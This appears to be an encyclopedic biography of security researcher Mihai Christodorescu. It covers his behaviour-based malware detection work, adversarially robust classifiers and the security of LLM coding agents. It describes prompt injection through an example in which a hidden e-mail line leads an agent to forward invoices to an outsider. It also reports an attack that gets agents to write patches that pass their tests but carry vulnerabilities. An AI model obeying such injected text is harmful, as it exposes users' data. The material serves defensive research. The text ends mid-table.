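# Mihai Christodorescu: from malware analysis to the security of AI agents

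## Career, collaborators and professional service

Mihai Christodorescu is a computer-security researcher at Google. Over some twenty years, he and his co-authors have argued for two positions. The older one is that a scanner should recognise malware (software written to do harm, such as viruses, worms and spyware) by what it does, because its writers can change how it looks with almost no effort. The newer one is that the security of AI agents (AI models that carry out a user's task by operating other software) has to come from the system around the model, because an attacker can mislead the model itself.

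### Wisconsin and the start-up

Christodorescu earned a degree at the University of California, Santa Barbara in 1999 and did his graduate work at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He first worked there on Paradyn, Barton Miller's project on measuring the performance of large programs. Its main technique, dynamic instrumentation, inserts extra code into a program while it is running. Christodorescu's early security work took the attacker's side, altering programs for which he had no source code. In a 2001 paper, he, Miller and four others used dynamic instrumentation to "create security holes", a phrase from the paper's subtitle. A 2003 technical report on his publication list describes how to bypass licence checks by rewriting a program's binary code.

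Both exercises depend on program analysis, which means working out what a program can do. Static analysis examines the code without running it. In principle it covers every path the program might take, including those that malware would follow only later, but the code may be hard to read, and its author may have obscured it deliberately. Dynamic analysis runs the program and records what happens. This captures real behaviour, but only from that one run, so there is nothing to record if malware stays inactive while it is being observed.

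His second project was the Wisconsin Safety Analyzer (WiSA) under Somesh Jha, who became his doctoral adviser and has been his main co-author ever since. By 2007 he was working on two topics, behaviour-based malware detection and the mining of malicious behaviour, according to his student home page, *Mihai Christodorescu*. He listed software protection, online reputation systems and the analysis of text strings in programs as earlier work.

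He and Jha were working on how malware evades detection. A malware detector sorts programs into malicious and benign, and malware writers keep probing it for mistakes. *Collaborative Research*, CPS-VO's summary of a Wisconsin grant that ran from 2007 to 2011, calls the result an arms race. Commercial scanners of the period relied mainly on signatures, which are fixed patterns of bytes or instructions taken from known malware. Malware writers get around signatures by obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it looks different but does the same thing, for instance by adding instructions that have no effect or by shuffling its parts and reconnecting them with jumps. The old signature then no longer matches, and the vendor has to write and ship a new one. McCloskey (2007) reported in *Madison, Berkeley Team Develop Malware Modeling Tool* that vendors were doing this weekly and sometimes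 daily. The Wisconsin alternative was to search for suspicious behaviour, such as reading an address book and then sending e-mails. Legitimate mail programs do that too, which is largely what makes the approach difficult.

He called his dissertation "Behavior-based Malware Detection". He received his doctorate in 2007, according to both the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Graduated Students and Postdocs*, Jha's list of his former students, and Academic Tree's *Mihai Christodorescu*, an entry in a database of academic lineages. The month is less certain, since his CV from those years gives May only as the expected date.

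The same CV lists two attempts to put the research into use: a transfer of technology to GrammaTech, a company that sells program-analysis tools, and a start-up, Securitas Technologies, also known as NovaShield. Inknowvation's *SAFE*, a record of US small-business research awards, gives both names for the firm and shows two awards from the National Science Foundation (NSF), $149,994 in 2006 and $500,000 in 2007. The first award was for work on spyware, and the plan still used signatures. It was to detect a new specimen by its behaviour on one computer, automatically generate a signature from it, and send that signature to every other machine on the network.

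By the second award the company had a prototype that worked without signatures. It watched the events a running process caused in the operating system and checked them against a security policy. A security policy states explicitly which actions and data flows a system allows; NovaShield's policies described which malicious behaviour to forbid and how to respond to it. The policy engine recorded earlier events, so it could connect individually harmless steps that happened at different times or in different processes. The company then planned to add a rollback, which would undo a process's changes to files and system settings once it broke a policy. Being able to undo damage lets a detector wait for more evidence before it acts, which reduces false alarms.

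NovaShield's prototype, SAFE (Secure Activity Filtering Engine), can be confused with an earlier research tool by Christodorescu and Jha that had the same acronym, the Static Analyzer for Executables. McCloskey's report refers to the earlier tool, which inspected code before it ran, whereas NovaShield's prototype monitored running processes.

It is unclear how large a part Christodorescu played in the company. Hines (2008), in *NSF-funded Anti-Malware Vendor Launches*, named Jha as co-founder and chief scientist. Hao Wang, another of Jha's doctoral students, was the principal investigator on the awards and went to work at the company. When NovaShield released its first product in November 2008, Christodorescu had been at IBM for about a year. The firm later licensed its detection technology to another anti-malware provider, according to the NSF grant record on Grantome, a database of research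 grants. The record does not name the licensee and reads like the company's own account, so it is weak evidence of commercial success.

### IBM, Qualcomm, Visa and Google

Christodorescu joined IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center in Hawthorne, New York, in the fall of 2007. This is the only career move for which he gives a date himself. The dates of later moves come mostly from publications, which lag behind job changes. RankDBLP, a site that arranges computer scientists' publications by year and venue, lists him as a coauthor with IBM's Reiner Sailer and Douglas Schales as late as 2016. That year he also published a paper with colleagues at Qualcomm Research Silicon Valley. The IBM article must have come out after he left IBM, so it doesn't show that he still worked there in 2016.

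Patent dates don't reliably show when he worked at each company either. A patent on malware detection, with co-inventors from his Visa period, came out in August 2025, when he was certainly at Google. The patents do show that he spent real working time at each company. Patent Leaderboard's *Mihai Christodorescu* lists 55 US patents, of which 21 belong to IBM, 17 to Visa, 16 to Qualcomm and one to the foundation that holds the University of Wisconsin's patents.

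Qualcomm makes chips for phones. Its lab's page, *Silicon Valley, California*, describes work on using machine learning to catch threats early, on the device and in the network, some of which the company sold as Snapdragon Smart Protect. In 2016, Man-Ki Yoon, Negin Salajegheh, Yin Chen and Christodorescu published a paper from the lab on predictive information-flow tracking. Information-flow tracking follows data after a program reads it, an idea that matters for Christodorescu's later work on agents. An ordinary permission determines whether an app can read a phone's contact list, but not where the app can then send it. Information-flow control adds that restriction by labeling the data when the app reads it and limiting where it can go. An app could then be allowed to read contacts and to use the internet, but not to send the contacts over the internet.

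He went from Qualcomm to Visa Research, the payment company's laboratory. He was probably there by 2019, since his papers with co-inventors on his Visa-era patents, such as Ke Wang and Minghua Xu, date from 2019 to 2023.

Christodorescu most likely moved to Google in 2022 or 2023, though the evidence conflicts. *Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI* (Barrett, Boyd and colleagues, 2023), a monograph that came out of a workshop at Google, lists him at the company. Google Research's staff page, *Mihai Christodorescu*, gives no start date but includes a second paper from 2023, on overlapping programming interfaces, with Google as its publisher. USENIX (2024), the association that runs one of the main security conferences, listed him under Google in August 2024. Two months later, *The Security Risks of Generative AI* (Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues, 2024), an article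 for the Computing Research Association, gave his affiliation as Visa Research. He could have returned to Visa for a few months, but an outdated affiliation copied from an old biography is a much simpler explanation, and every other source from 2023 onwards places him at Google.

He is a research scientist in security and privacy there. Some of his work is about Android, including surveys of what app developers think of new privacy rules. The rest is increasingly about large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and produce text or computer code. An AI agent runs an LLM in a loop to use tools such as a database, a web browser or a mailbox. The model picks a tool, software outside the model runs it, and the result goes back to the model, which picks the next step.

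That loop makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read. Suppose someone asks an agent to summarise the day's e-mail, and one message contains a line telling the agent to forward all invoices to an outside address. The user's request and the attacker's line reach the model in the same stream of text, and it may act on either. If it has a tool for sending mail, it can send the invoices before anyone reads the summary. Reading and then sending was also the suspicious pair of actions in the 2007 malware example, but an agent is a program the user chose to run.

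### The people he publishes with

Christodorescu almost always publishes with coauthors. RankDBLP lists 78 entries for him, counting a preprint and its published version separately, and he is the sole author of only one, a 2012 item from the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS). He therefore shares the positions in his papers with his coauthors, and these groups of coauthors have many members in common.

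Jha is a coauthor on 29 of the 78 entries. He is on 15 of the 30 from 2003 to 2013, but only 3 of the 27 from 2014 to 2022, when Christodorescu was mostly writing about phones, payments and cryptography with colleagues in industry. After the arrival of generative AI, Jha is on 11 of the 18 from 2023 to 2025. The two positions fall in the first and last of these periods, when the men wrote together most.

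| Collaborator | Years of joint publications | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Somesh Jha | 2003 to 2026, with gaps | Doctoral adviser at Wisconsin |
| Dawn Song | 2005, 2007, 2023, 2026 | Malware detection, later generative AI |
| Christopher Kruegel | 2007 to 2012 | Malware behaviour |
| Matt Fredrikson | 2009 to 2013 | Jha's doctoral student during the IBM years |
| Reiner Sailer | 2009 to 2016 | Colleague at IBM |
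| Khawaja Shams | From 2023 | Colleague at Google |
| Ashish Hooda | From 2024 | Models that write code, then agents |
| Earlence Fernandes | From 2025 | Agent security, from UC San Diego |

Many of these collaborators came from Jha's research group. Fredrikson finished his doctorate there in 2015, eight years after Christodorescu, and by then they had written seven pieces together. Vinod Ganapathy, who graduated in the same year as Christodorescu, wrote with him again in 2011. Drew Davidson and Vaibhav Rastogi, both later students of Jha's, wrote with him in 2017. Christodorescu worked with Sailer, and later with Shams, through his employment.

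Song has worked with Christodorescu over the longest period after Jha, but on far fewer papers. She co-wrote one of the main malware papers in 2005 and co-edited the book that followed. RankDBLP then lists nothing by the two of them until the generative-AI monograph, sixteen years after the book. Kruegel wrote four papers with Christodorescu within six years, all on malware.

### Editing, reviewing and organising

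His first large piece of service came while he was still a student. In August 2005 the US Army Research Office and the Department of Homeland Security held a two-day workshop on malware detection in Arlington, Virginia. Christodorescu, Jha, Song, Douglas Maughan and Cliff Wang edited the proceedings, which Springer published in October 2006 as *Malware Detection*. Maughan and Wang came from the two government bodies. Christodorescu and Shai Rubin, a fellow student, contributed a chapter on whether cooperating intrusion detectors can get around the base-rate fallacy. The fallacy is a persistent problem in this field because attacks are so rare among ordinary events that even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms.

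In 2007 Christodorescu listed WORM, the CCS workshop on recurring malcode, among his program-committee duties. Program committees review submitted papers and decide which to accept. Kruegel chaired the workshop, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Professional Activities*, a record of Kruegel's service, and the two published their first joint paper that year. Christodorescu and Ting Yu later edited the proceedings of BADGERS 2012, another CCS workshop, on collecting data for security experiments.

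Of the reviewing roles that organisers have confirmed, Christodorescu's most important was on the program committee of the August 2024 USENIX Security Symposium. Davide Balzarotti, one of the two chairs that year, had been his co-author in 2010 and 2012. Christodorescu and Jha had published their first malware paper at the same symposium in 2003.

Since then his service has shifted towards AI, as his research has. He and Jha moderated a panel on generative AI at the Computing Research Association's 2024 conference at Snowbird. They then worked with Fernandes, Shams and John Mitchell of Stanford to organise SAGAI, a workshop on secure AI agents held at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in San Francisco on 15 May 2025. On the workshop's page, the organisers already state the second position briefly, writing that the risks of agents call for a "holistic" treatment that includes the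 ordinary software around the model. In December 2025 Christodorescu (2025) announced that the workshop would return the following May and accept a limited number of research papers for the first time.

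## Detecting malware by its behaviour instead of its code patterns

The older of Christodorescu's two positions began as a criticism of commercial virus scanners, although those scanners had considerable advantages. Matching a signature is a text search that takes little time per file, and an innocent program will rarely contain a long pattern by chance. The vendor can cover a new virus by adding a pattern, without changing the scanner. Dalla Preda, Christodorescu and colleagues attributed the wide use of signatures to their low rate of false alarms and their ease of use in *A Semantics-Based Approach to Malware Detection* (2007).

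One signature can also cover several versions of a virus. Christodorescu and Jha acknowledged in *Static Analysis of Executables to Detect Malicious Patterns* (2003) that a single pattern catches versions 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 of the Chernobyl virus, which differ mainly in the date they activate. By then, vendors had also gone beyond searching for plain strings. Some scanners ran a suspect program in a simulated machine, waited for an encrypted virus to decrypt itself, and searched the memory for the signature.

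### How the scanners failed

Christodorescu and Jha tested three products, from Norton, McAfee and Command, on four known viruses. Every product detected all four in their original form, but missed all four after the researchers added do-nothing instructions and shuffled the code. Adding do-nothing instructions was enough to make Norton miss Chernobyl. The viruses were old. Chernobyl had peaked in 1998 and Hare, another of the four, in 1996.

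The 2003 test used only four viruses. A year later, in *Testing Malware Detectors*, Christodorescu and Jha (2004) tested eight viruses written in Visual Basic, with between 31 and 5,592 altered versions of each, and replaced Command's scanner with one from Sophos. The results varied much more than in 2003. McAfee's product caught nearly every version in which only the variable names had changed, while reordered or encoded code caused far more misses. For the Melissa virus, McAfee missed 5% of the altered versions, Norton 87% and Sophos all of them.

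They could partly explain the differences, because they had worked out many of the signatures from the scanners' verdicts alone. Sophos used the whole text of Melissa as its signature, which makes a false alarm very unlikely but leaves the signature fragile. But signature length doesn't explain all the differences. Norton recognised a virus called Lucky2 by only 6% of its text and still missed 85% of the altered versions. The researchers also ran into a false alarm when one of them saved the draft with the table of extracted signatures in it, and the anti-virus program on that computer declared the document infected and quarantined it.

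### SAFE

The 2003 paper came with an alternative, the Static Analyzer for Executables (SAFE), which works in three steps.

1. SAFE translates the file back into processor instructions and builds a control-flow graph for each procedure, a map of which instruction can run after which. Moving code around in the file makes little difference here, because the graph follows the order of execution.
2. An annotator labels the points of the graph with abstract patterns, such as "copy Y into X". X and Y are placeholders for any of the processor's registers, its small named storage slots. Instructions with no effect get the label "irrelevant".
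3. A detector compares the labelled graph with an automaton, a chain of states that stands for the virus. Each step from one state to the next requires one abstract pattern, and irrelevant instructions leave the state unchanged.

Write L(P) for the sequences of patterns that the labelled program P can produce, and L(b(M)) for the sequences that the automaton M accepts once a binding b has fixed which register each placeholder means. SAFE reports the virus if

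L(P) ∩ ⋃_b L(b(M)) ≠ ∅

In words, some path through the program has to spell out the virus's pattern under one consistent choice of registers.

In Christodorescu and Jha's tests, SAFE found all the altered versions and raised no false alarms on four clean programs, which is far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. It was also slow, taking about 18 seconds to check the Minesweeper game and 16 minutes to check Apple's QuickTime player, a file of about one megabyte. Those times are for a single virus and exclude the time commercial tools spent on disassembly. The two researchers called some of the running times "unacceptably large".

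SAFE's speed was perhaps a smaller problem than its reliance on code signatures. It undid some of a program's obfuscation, which made it a much better signature matcher, but it still compared the program with the code of one particular virus. Detection based on descriptions of behaviour came two years later.

### Templates that describe an effect

*Semantics-Aware Malware Detection* (2005), by Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues, observes that variants of a worm keep certain behaviours, such as unscrambling their own code or searching a mail folder for email addresses. It describes each behaviour with a template, a short program that has variables in place of registers and symbolic constants in place of fixed values such as memory addresses.

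A program satisfies a template if it contains a sequence of instructions with the same effect as the template, for some starting state and some way of filling in the template's blanks. To have the same effect, the instructions must leave every memory location that the template changes with the same value as the template does, when both start with the same memory contents. They must also make the template's requests to the operating system in the same order, possibly with others in between. If the template finishes by jumping into memory it has just changed, the program must do so as well.

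The example below is simplified from theirs. The template copies a block of data, changing each item on the way, and then runs the result as code. "mem(A)" means the contents of memory at address A.

```
TEMPLATE                FRAGMENT 1            FRAGMENT 2
A = FROM                p = 100               m = 700
B = TO                  q = 500               n = 900
until A = END:          until p = 200:        until m = 750:

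k = m + 1
  mem(B) = mem(A)+KEY     mem(q) = mem(p)+3     mem(n) = mem(k-1)+8
  A = A + 1               p = p + 1             m = m + 1
  B = B + 1               q = q + 1             n = n + 1
go to TO                go to 500             go to 900
```

The fragments use different registers, addresses and keys, so a byte pattern from the first would not match the second, but both fit the template. A is p throughout the first fragment. In the second, A is m in most lines but k − 1 in the line that reads the data, so the detector has to prove that m and k − 1 are equal whenever the program reaches that line.

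Christodorescu and his co-authors proved that no algorithm can settle such questions for every program, because a perfect template matcher would also solve the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Their detector therefore returns either "yes" or "don't know". It pairs each template instruction with a program instruction and checks that values stay unchanged between where the program sets them and where it uses them. For each check it tries fast methods first, such as a library of instruction sequences known to do nothing, and uses automatic theorem provers only when those fail.

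The test set consisted of 21 e-mail worms, seven each from the Netsky, Beagle and Sober families. Christodorescu and his colleagues wrote one template for self-decryption, based on the code of a single Netsky worm, and another for mass mailing. The decryption template matched all 18 worms the tool could process. The disassembler failed on the other three, all from the Netsky family, and the reported 100% detection rate excludes them. The mailing template matched Netsky and, after small changes, Beagle, but none of the Sober worms, which relied on a software library the prototype didn't support. McAfee needed 13 signatures for the same test set.

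They also ran the detector on 2,000 harmless Windows programs, and it raised no false alarms on those that could be disassembled. Checking a program took 165.5 seconds on average. They then padded one Beagle worm with three kinds of irrelevant code, making 20 versions with each kind. The detector caught 100%, 100% and 95% of them, while McAfee caught 75%, 25% and 5%.

These are good results for a prototype, but the tool fell short of its own definition, which was about a program's effects, because it still depended a good deal on how the program produced them. For example, a template might set ten items of a list to zero, one after another. A program that clears the even positions first and then the odd ones has the same effect, but the detector misses it because the writes come in a different order. It could also miss a multiplication by two that the program performs by shifting bits.

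### What one can prove about a detector

Test results like these depend on which disguises the testers try. Dalla Preda and colleagues wanted to prove that a detector can handle a whole class of disguises. They call a detector sound for an obfuscation if it reports only programs that contain malware disguised in that way, which means it raises no false alarms. It is complete for the obfuscation if it reports every such program, which means it misses none.

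The method is to translate the detector into an equivalent one that works on execution traces, the sequences of states a program passes through when it runs. The next step is to show that the disguise doesn't change the part of the trace the detector looks at. This shows that the 2005 detector is complete for reordered code, renamed variables and inserted do-nothing code, but only to a limited extent for instructions swapped for equivalent ones. A further proof shows that the detector isn't complete for all disguises that preserve the original behaviour.

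The guarantees assume that the detector has perfect "oracles". One supplies the program's exact control-flow graph, and another correctly decides whether a stretch of code leaves a value unchanged. No real tool has either, and the disassembler had already failed on three of the 21 worms. The 2005 soundness proof guarantees that a reported program fits the template, but a legitimate program that unpacks itself in memory may fit it too. Whether that counts as a false alarm depends on how well the template was chosen.

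### Learning the descriptions from examples

Choosing templates took experts a long time. In *Mining Specifications of Malicious Behavior*, Christodorescu, Jha and Kruegel (2007) replaced this work with a comparison between malware and ordinary software. They also examined system calls instead of code. System calls are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, change a setting or send data. Malware can compute its values in many ways, but it has to make these requests to affect the rest of the machine.

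Their algorithm, MiniMal, runs a malware sample in a contained environment, runs some benign programs, and records the system calls of each. It then builds a dependence graph for every program, linking two calls if one uses a result of the other, for example if a program opens a system setting and then deletes a value through the handle it got back. Calls that don't depend on each other aren't linked, so reordering them doesn't change the graph. Finally, MiniMal looks for a minimal piece of the malware's graph that occurs in none of the benign graphs and uses it as the description of the malicious behaviour.

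The paper calls the results "qualitatively equivalent" to descriptions that Symantec's analysts had written by hand. However, what the method counts as malicious depends on which benign programs it uses for comparison. If none of them updates itself, the description of malware may include self-updating.

Three years later, Fredrikson, Jha and colleagues, in *Synthesizing Near-Optimal Malware Specifications from Suspicious Behaviors* (2010), extended the comparison to many malware families at once. Christodorescu and Sailer were among the authors, with Xifeng Yan of UC Santa Barbara, and Fredrikson did the work during an internship at IBM. Their tool, HOLMES, first sorts the malware into groups that behave alike. Within each group it looks for pieces of graph that separate malware from benign programs well, and it scores a piece G by information gain:

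Gain(S, G) = H(S) − ( |S_G|/|S| · H(S_G) + |S∖S_G|/|S| · H(S∖S_G) )

S is the collection of program graphs, S_G is those that contain G, and H is entropy, which measures the uncertainty about whether a program drawn from a collection is malicious. A piece scores high if knowing whether a program's graph contains it removes most of that uncertainty.

HOLMES extracted three such behaviours, among others, from a spyware family called Ldpinch. The spyware sends out information about the machine's installed fixes, adds itself to the list of programs that start with the computer, and puts itself on the firewall's list of allowed programs. Symantec's analysts had reported the first two, and the third was new as far as the authors knew. A detector that required all three would miss spyware that doesn't alter the firewall's list. HOLMES therefore searches for combinations that match as much malware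 as possible and few or no benign programs. Since the number of combinations grows exponentially, it samples them to find a near-optimal answer.

HOLMES detected 86% of malware it had not seen before, with no false positives. Commercial signature scanners detected 55%, and other behaviour-based detectors 62 to 64%. On this evidence, moving from signatures to behaviour added only seven to nine percentage points, while working out which behaviours to look for added over twenty more.

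### The objections, some of them from his co-authors

*Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (2007), by Andreas Moser, Christopher Kruegel and Engin Kirda, made the strongest case against the static half of this work. Kruegel also co-wrote the specification-mining paper that year. The three built a tool that disguises constants in a program, so that a static analyser can't determine where a jump leads or which memory location an instruction uses. Programs disguised this way evaded advanced semantics-based detectors as well as ordinary scanners. They also showed that recovering the hidden values can be made provably hard for any static analyser, and concluded that static analysis alone might no longer be enough to detect malware.

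This affects the 2007 proofs at their weakest point, the assumption of perfect oracles. The theorems remain true, but an attacker can make sure that such oracles don't exist. The definition of a template is much less affected, because the disguised program still has its effect when it runs, and an observer can record its system calls, which is how MiniMal and HOLMES got their data.

In *Mining malware specifications through static reachability analysis*, Macedo and Touili (2013) returned to static analysis because, they argued, learning from recordings of a running program can't guarantee coverage of all its behaviours. They still supported detecting malware by its behaviour, writing that one signature for the meaning of a behaviour can replace any number of code-pattern signatures. Neither static analysis nor running the program is enough by itself against a determined opponent.

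The other objection is about false alarms. Most tests of behavioural detectors had used a small set of benign programs, often run briefly by the researchers themselves. *AccessMiner* (2010), by Lanzi, Balzarotti, Christodorescu and colleagues, used system calls collected from computers that ordinary people were using for their own work. Simple detectors based on sequences of calls had serious trouble with that variety. The team did better by modelling how benign programs in general use files and system settings, and treating departures from that as suspicious. A result of zero false positives therefore depends as much on the test programs as on the detector.

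With Davide Canali, Andrea Lanzi and others, Christodorescu compared more than 200 ways of modelling program behaviour in *A Quantitative Study of Accuracy in System Call-Based Malware Detection* (2012). The models varied in what they recorded about system calls and how they combined them, and together they produced over 220 million signatures. Accuracy did not simply increase with a model's complexity. Christodorescu and his co-authors concluded that researchers have to test models to find the best one, because reasoning alone can't identify it. That conclusion is awkward for the line of work he helped found, which had argued from the meaning of programs since 2005.

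The case against relying on signatures alone has held up well. The more ambitious hope was that a tool could reliably determine what a program does from its code, even when the program's author is trying to prevent this. That hope has not been fulfilled. Signatures also keep their advantage on known, unchanged malware, which they can detect without a theorem prover. Later researchers still used behavioural descriptions but obtained them differently. In *Automated Synthesis of Semantic Malware Signatures using Maximum Satisfiability*, Feng, Bastani and colleagues (2016) learned descriptions of Android malware families from very few samples of each, by searching for the most suspicious subgraph that all the samples share.

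## From phones and payments to machine-learning models

Between his two positions, Christodorescu worked on whatever his employers needed to protect, which at IBM included company networks. Firewalls usually let through requests to DNS, the system that turns names like example.com into network addresses, so spyware can smuggle data out by hiding it in the names it looks up. In *Practical Comprehensive Bounds on Surreptitious Communication Over DNS* (2013), Paxson, Christodorescu and colleagues set out to limit how much data can escape this way. Christodorescu had moved to Qualcomm by the time it was published, but five of his co-authors were at IBM, and the work probably began there.

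At Qualcomm, his monitoring work moved onto the phone, with the information-flow tracking and on-device threat detection described earlier. At Visa, some of his work was on payments and cryptography, which has little to do with either position. But he also returned to the problem he had worked on in Wisconsin, this time with Yizhen Wang and Ke Wang, two machine-learning researchers at Visa. If malware writers can keep rewriting a program until the scanner no longer flags it, a scanner that learns from examples is no better than one that matches signatures.

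### Removing the disguise before the scan

Their answer built on an idea from 2005. Besides designing detectors that could recognize obfuscated malware, the Wisconsin group had tried removing the obfuscation and leaving the detector unchanged. *Malware normalization*, by Christodorescu, Kinder and colleagues (2005), described a tool that turns a disguised program back into a plain one, which any commercial scanner can then check. The 2007 journal version, *Software Transformations to Improve Malware Detection*, by Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues, gave a commercial reason for this approach. New semantics-based detectors, including the group's own, faced "an uphill battle" because so many customers already had the old scanners.

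The normalizer undoes three kinds of disguise. The first is packing, which compresses or encrypts a program and adds a short routine that restores it in memory. The normalizer runs the packed file in an emulator, records everything it writes to memory, and stops it as soon as it jumps to an address it has written to. By then the hidden code is in memory, and the normalizer saves it as an ordinary program file. The second is reordering, which is easier to undo. If a program can reach an instruction only through jumps, one of the jumps is superfluous, so the normalizer replaces it with the instruction. The third is junk code. To remove it, the normalizer takes self-contained fragments of code and tries to show that each leaves all registers and memory unchanged, using the same kind of checks as the semantics-aware detector.

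This doesn't always recover the original program. Suppose the original adds 1 to a register, and the disguised version adds 1, subtracts 1, adds 2 and subtracts 1. Deleting the first two instructions as junk leaves "add 2, subtract 1", while deleting the last three leaves "add 1". Either result works if the normalizer always deletes junk in the same way and the vendor takes its signatures from normalized samples.

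When the researchers inserted a lot of junk code into ten viruses, Sophos's scanner caught 7.5% of the variants and McAfee's caught 25%. After normalization, both scanners, along with Norton's and ClamAV's, caught all of these variants and all of those with reordered code. Detection of packed malware also improved, but not to 100%, because some signatures depended on the program's starting address, which unpacking had changed.

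Christodorescu and colleagues made the test variants themselves, using the disguises they had designed the normalizer to remove, which makes the perfect scores less impressive. An attacker could still write code that is hard to disassemble, or add junk code containing loops, which the normalizer might fail to recognise.

### A classifier that sees only the normal form

A malware author can change most of a file as long as the program still works, but much of the research on fooling machine-learning models assumes that the attacker makes small changes, such as shifting every pixel of a picture slightly. *Robust Learning against Relational Adversaries* therefore defines attackers by the kinds of change they can make, regardless of size. Wang, Alhanahnah, Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues published the paper in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

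Let R be the set of pairs (x, z) such that one permitted change turns x into z. Write x →* z if any number of such changes, including none, leads from x to z. A classifier f is robust at x if

f(z) = f(x) for every z with x →* z

Its robust accuracy is the share of inputs on which it is both robust and correct.

Their defence, normalize-and-predict, uses a normalizer N that picks one representative from each group of programs that the attacker can turn into one another. The model f trains on N(x) instead of x, and it classifies a new program by computing f(N(x)). If N maps a disguised program and the original to the same representative, the model receives the same input for both and gives the same output. This holds for any kind of model, however long the attacker searches.

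It can lower accuracy on ordinary samples, though. Suppose most malware authors use the open version of some system function, while honest programs use a secured version. A classifier could learn to rely on that difference and do well until a malware author switched. Treating the two versions as one removes that clue. But Wang and his co-authors proved that merging programs in this way doesn't lower the best achievable robust accuracy, because a clue that attackers can change at will doesn't help against them.

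Changes that the attacker can't reverse need different treatment. If the attacker can turn x into z₁, which is harmless, or into z₂, which is malicious, merging all three forces the model to give z₁ and z₂ the same verdict. *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of this work, merged all programs connected by a chain of changes. The NeurIPS version merges only programs that the attacker can change into each other. It handles the other changes with adversarial training, which trains the model on examples that an attack algorithm has altered.

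The malware test used 38,000 Windows programs, half of them malicious. The classifiers' only input was which of 22,761 system functions each program used. The attacker knew everything about the classifier and could add functions or swap them for equivalents. The researchers had sorted equivalent functions into nearly 2,000 groups.

| Detector | Malware missed, no attack | Malware missed, under attack | False alarms |
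|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 6.2% | 100% | 10.0% |
| Earlier defence, trained against added functions only | 6.4% | 89.9% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training against additions and swaps | 5.8% | 27.9% | 12.1% |
| Normalized swaps, adversarial training against additions | 5.0% | 5.5% | 11.9% |

The attack barely affects the combined method. Still, none of these detectors would be usable as a virus scanner on its own, since even the best raises a false alarm on at least one harmless program in ten. Part of the problem is that the detectors work from a summary containing little information about each program. Wang and colleagues note that ransomware and a zip tool may look identical in such a summary, and no training method can separate identical inputs.

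A second experiment, on identifying which of 204 programmers had written a piece of C++ code, shows how far the guarantee holds. Attacks cut an undefended neural network's accuracy from 88.4% to 21.1%. With normalization, accuracy started lower, at 78.7%, but fell only to 71.2%. Adversarial training took more than 20 days and gave 30.8% accuracy under attack, while normalization added less than 12 hours to training.

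The normalizer covered 35 of the attack's 42 kinds of change, and when the attacker could also use the other seven, accuracy dropped to 49.9%. The normalizer therefore protects only against the changes it covers. Finding an exact list of substitutes for system functions takes too much computation to be practical, according to a 2023 paper by Christodorescu, Anh Pham and Jha, whose abstract Google Research reproduces.

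### Models that write code

At Google, Christodorescu began to study models that complete and repair programs. In *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024) tested models using the malware writers' trick of rewriting a program without changing what it does. They took correct solutions to programming exercises and, for instance, renamed variables, swapped two independent statements, or negated the condition of an if-statement and exchanged its branches. They then cut off the original and the rewritten solution at the same point, asked a model to finish each, and ran the exercise's tests on both completed programs.

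Let A be 1 if the finished program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The average mutation effect is then the mean, over all the exercises, of

|A(rewritten) − A(original)|

A model that follows the logic of the code should score close to zero. The researchers tested ten models with five kinds of rewriting that covered four programming concepts. The largest effect, 34%, occurred in the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 when they renamed a variable partway through the program. Swapping independent statements had the smallest effects, about 5 to 13%.

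The results of StarCoder, an open model for code, dropped by 17 points when ">" became "<=" (with the branches exchanged to match), but by only 1.5 points in the reverse case. The ">" sign was nearly four times as common as "<=" in its training data, so StarCoder was probably relying in part on patterns that were common there.

Hooda and colleagues concluded that the models of the time did not understand how data and control move through a program. But larger models already handled renamed variables better, and the result is now mostly of historical interest. By 2026, agents could make working changes to whole software projects, and the more pressing question was whether those changes were safe.

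Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with SusVibes, a benchmark that checks separately whether an agent's code works and whether it is secure. Across 12 combinations of agents and models, less than 10% of the solutions were secure on average. Hints about which weaknesses to avoid raised security by only about three percentage points and lowered the share of working solutions by up to seven. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) later reported that the agent OpenCode, running GPT-5.4, passed the benchmark's functional tests on 93% of tasks and its security tests on 28%.

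An attacker can also cause such failures deliberately. *When "Correct" Is Not Safe* (Peng, Song and colleagues, 2026), which Christodorescu co-wrote, examines patches that pass every test but still contain a vulnerability. All 12 combinations of agent and model in the study were vulnerable to the attack, which takes a single query and needs no access to the model's internals. For one type of flaw that exposes confidential information, it succeeded 40.7% of the time against GPT-5 Mini in the OpenHands agent. That figure comes from a single setting, so it doesn't show how often agents fail in general. It does show that passing the tests is weak evidence of safety, because tests mostly check that a program does what its users want and can miss something extra that it does for an attacker.

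### Agents that find flaws

The same abilities can help defenders. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (Ni, Christodorescu and Jia, 2026) presents LLMVD.js, a set of agents that look for flaws in packages for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser. A taint-style vulnerability lets an outsider's input reach a dangerous operation unchecked. For example, the package arpping inserted the network address it received into a system command, so a caller could add a command of their own.

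Conventional tools trace such paths with hand-built models of JavaScript, which are laborious to maintain because the language is so flexible. LLMVD.js gives the work to four agents in turn:

1. The first lists every suspicious place in the code, erring on the side of too many.
2. The second discards those that an outsider probably can't exploit.
3. The third works out what input would trigger the flaw.
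4. The fourth writes an exploit and runs it in a sandbox.

An ordinary program then checks whether the exploit worked, for instance whether it read a file planted for the test. This avoids the undecidable question that limited the 2005 malware detector, because one working exploit proves there is a flaw without anyone having to reason about every possible run of the program. However, a failed search doesn't show that the package is safe.

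The table gives the number of packages for which each tool produced a working exploit. For LLMVD.js, it counts only exploits that also passed a manual review.

| Tool | 517 packages with published flaws | 259 packages with unpublished flaws | 260 recently released packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAST | 111 | 107 | 2 |
| NodeMedic-FINE | 42 | 127 | 0 |
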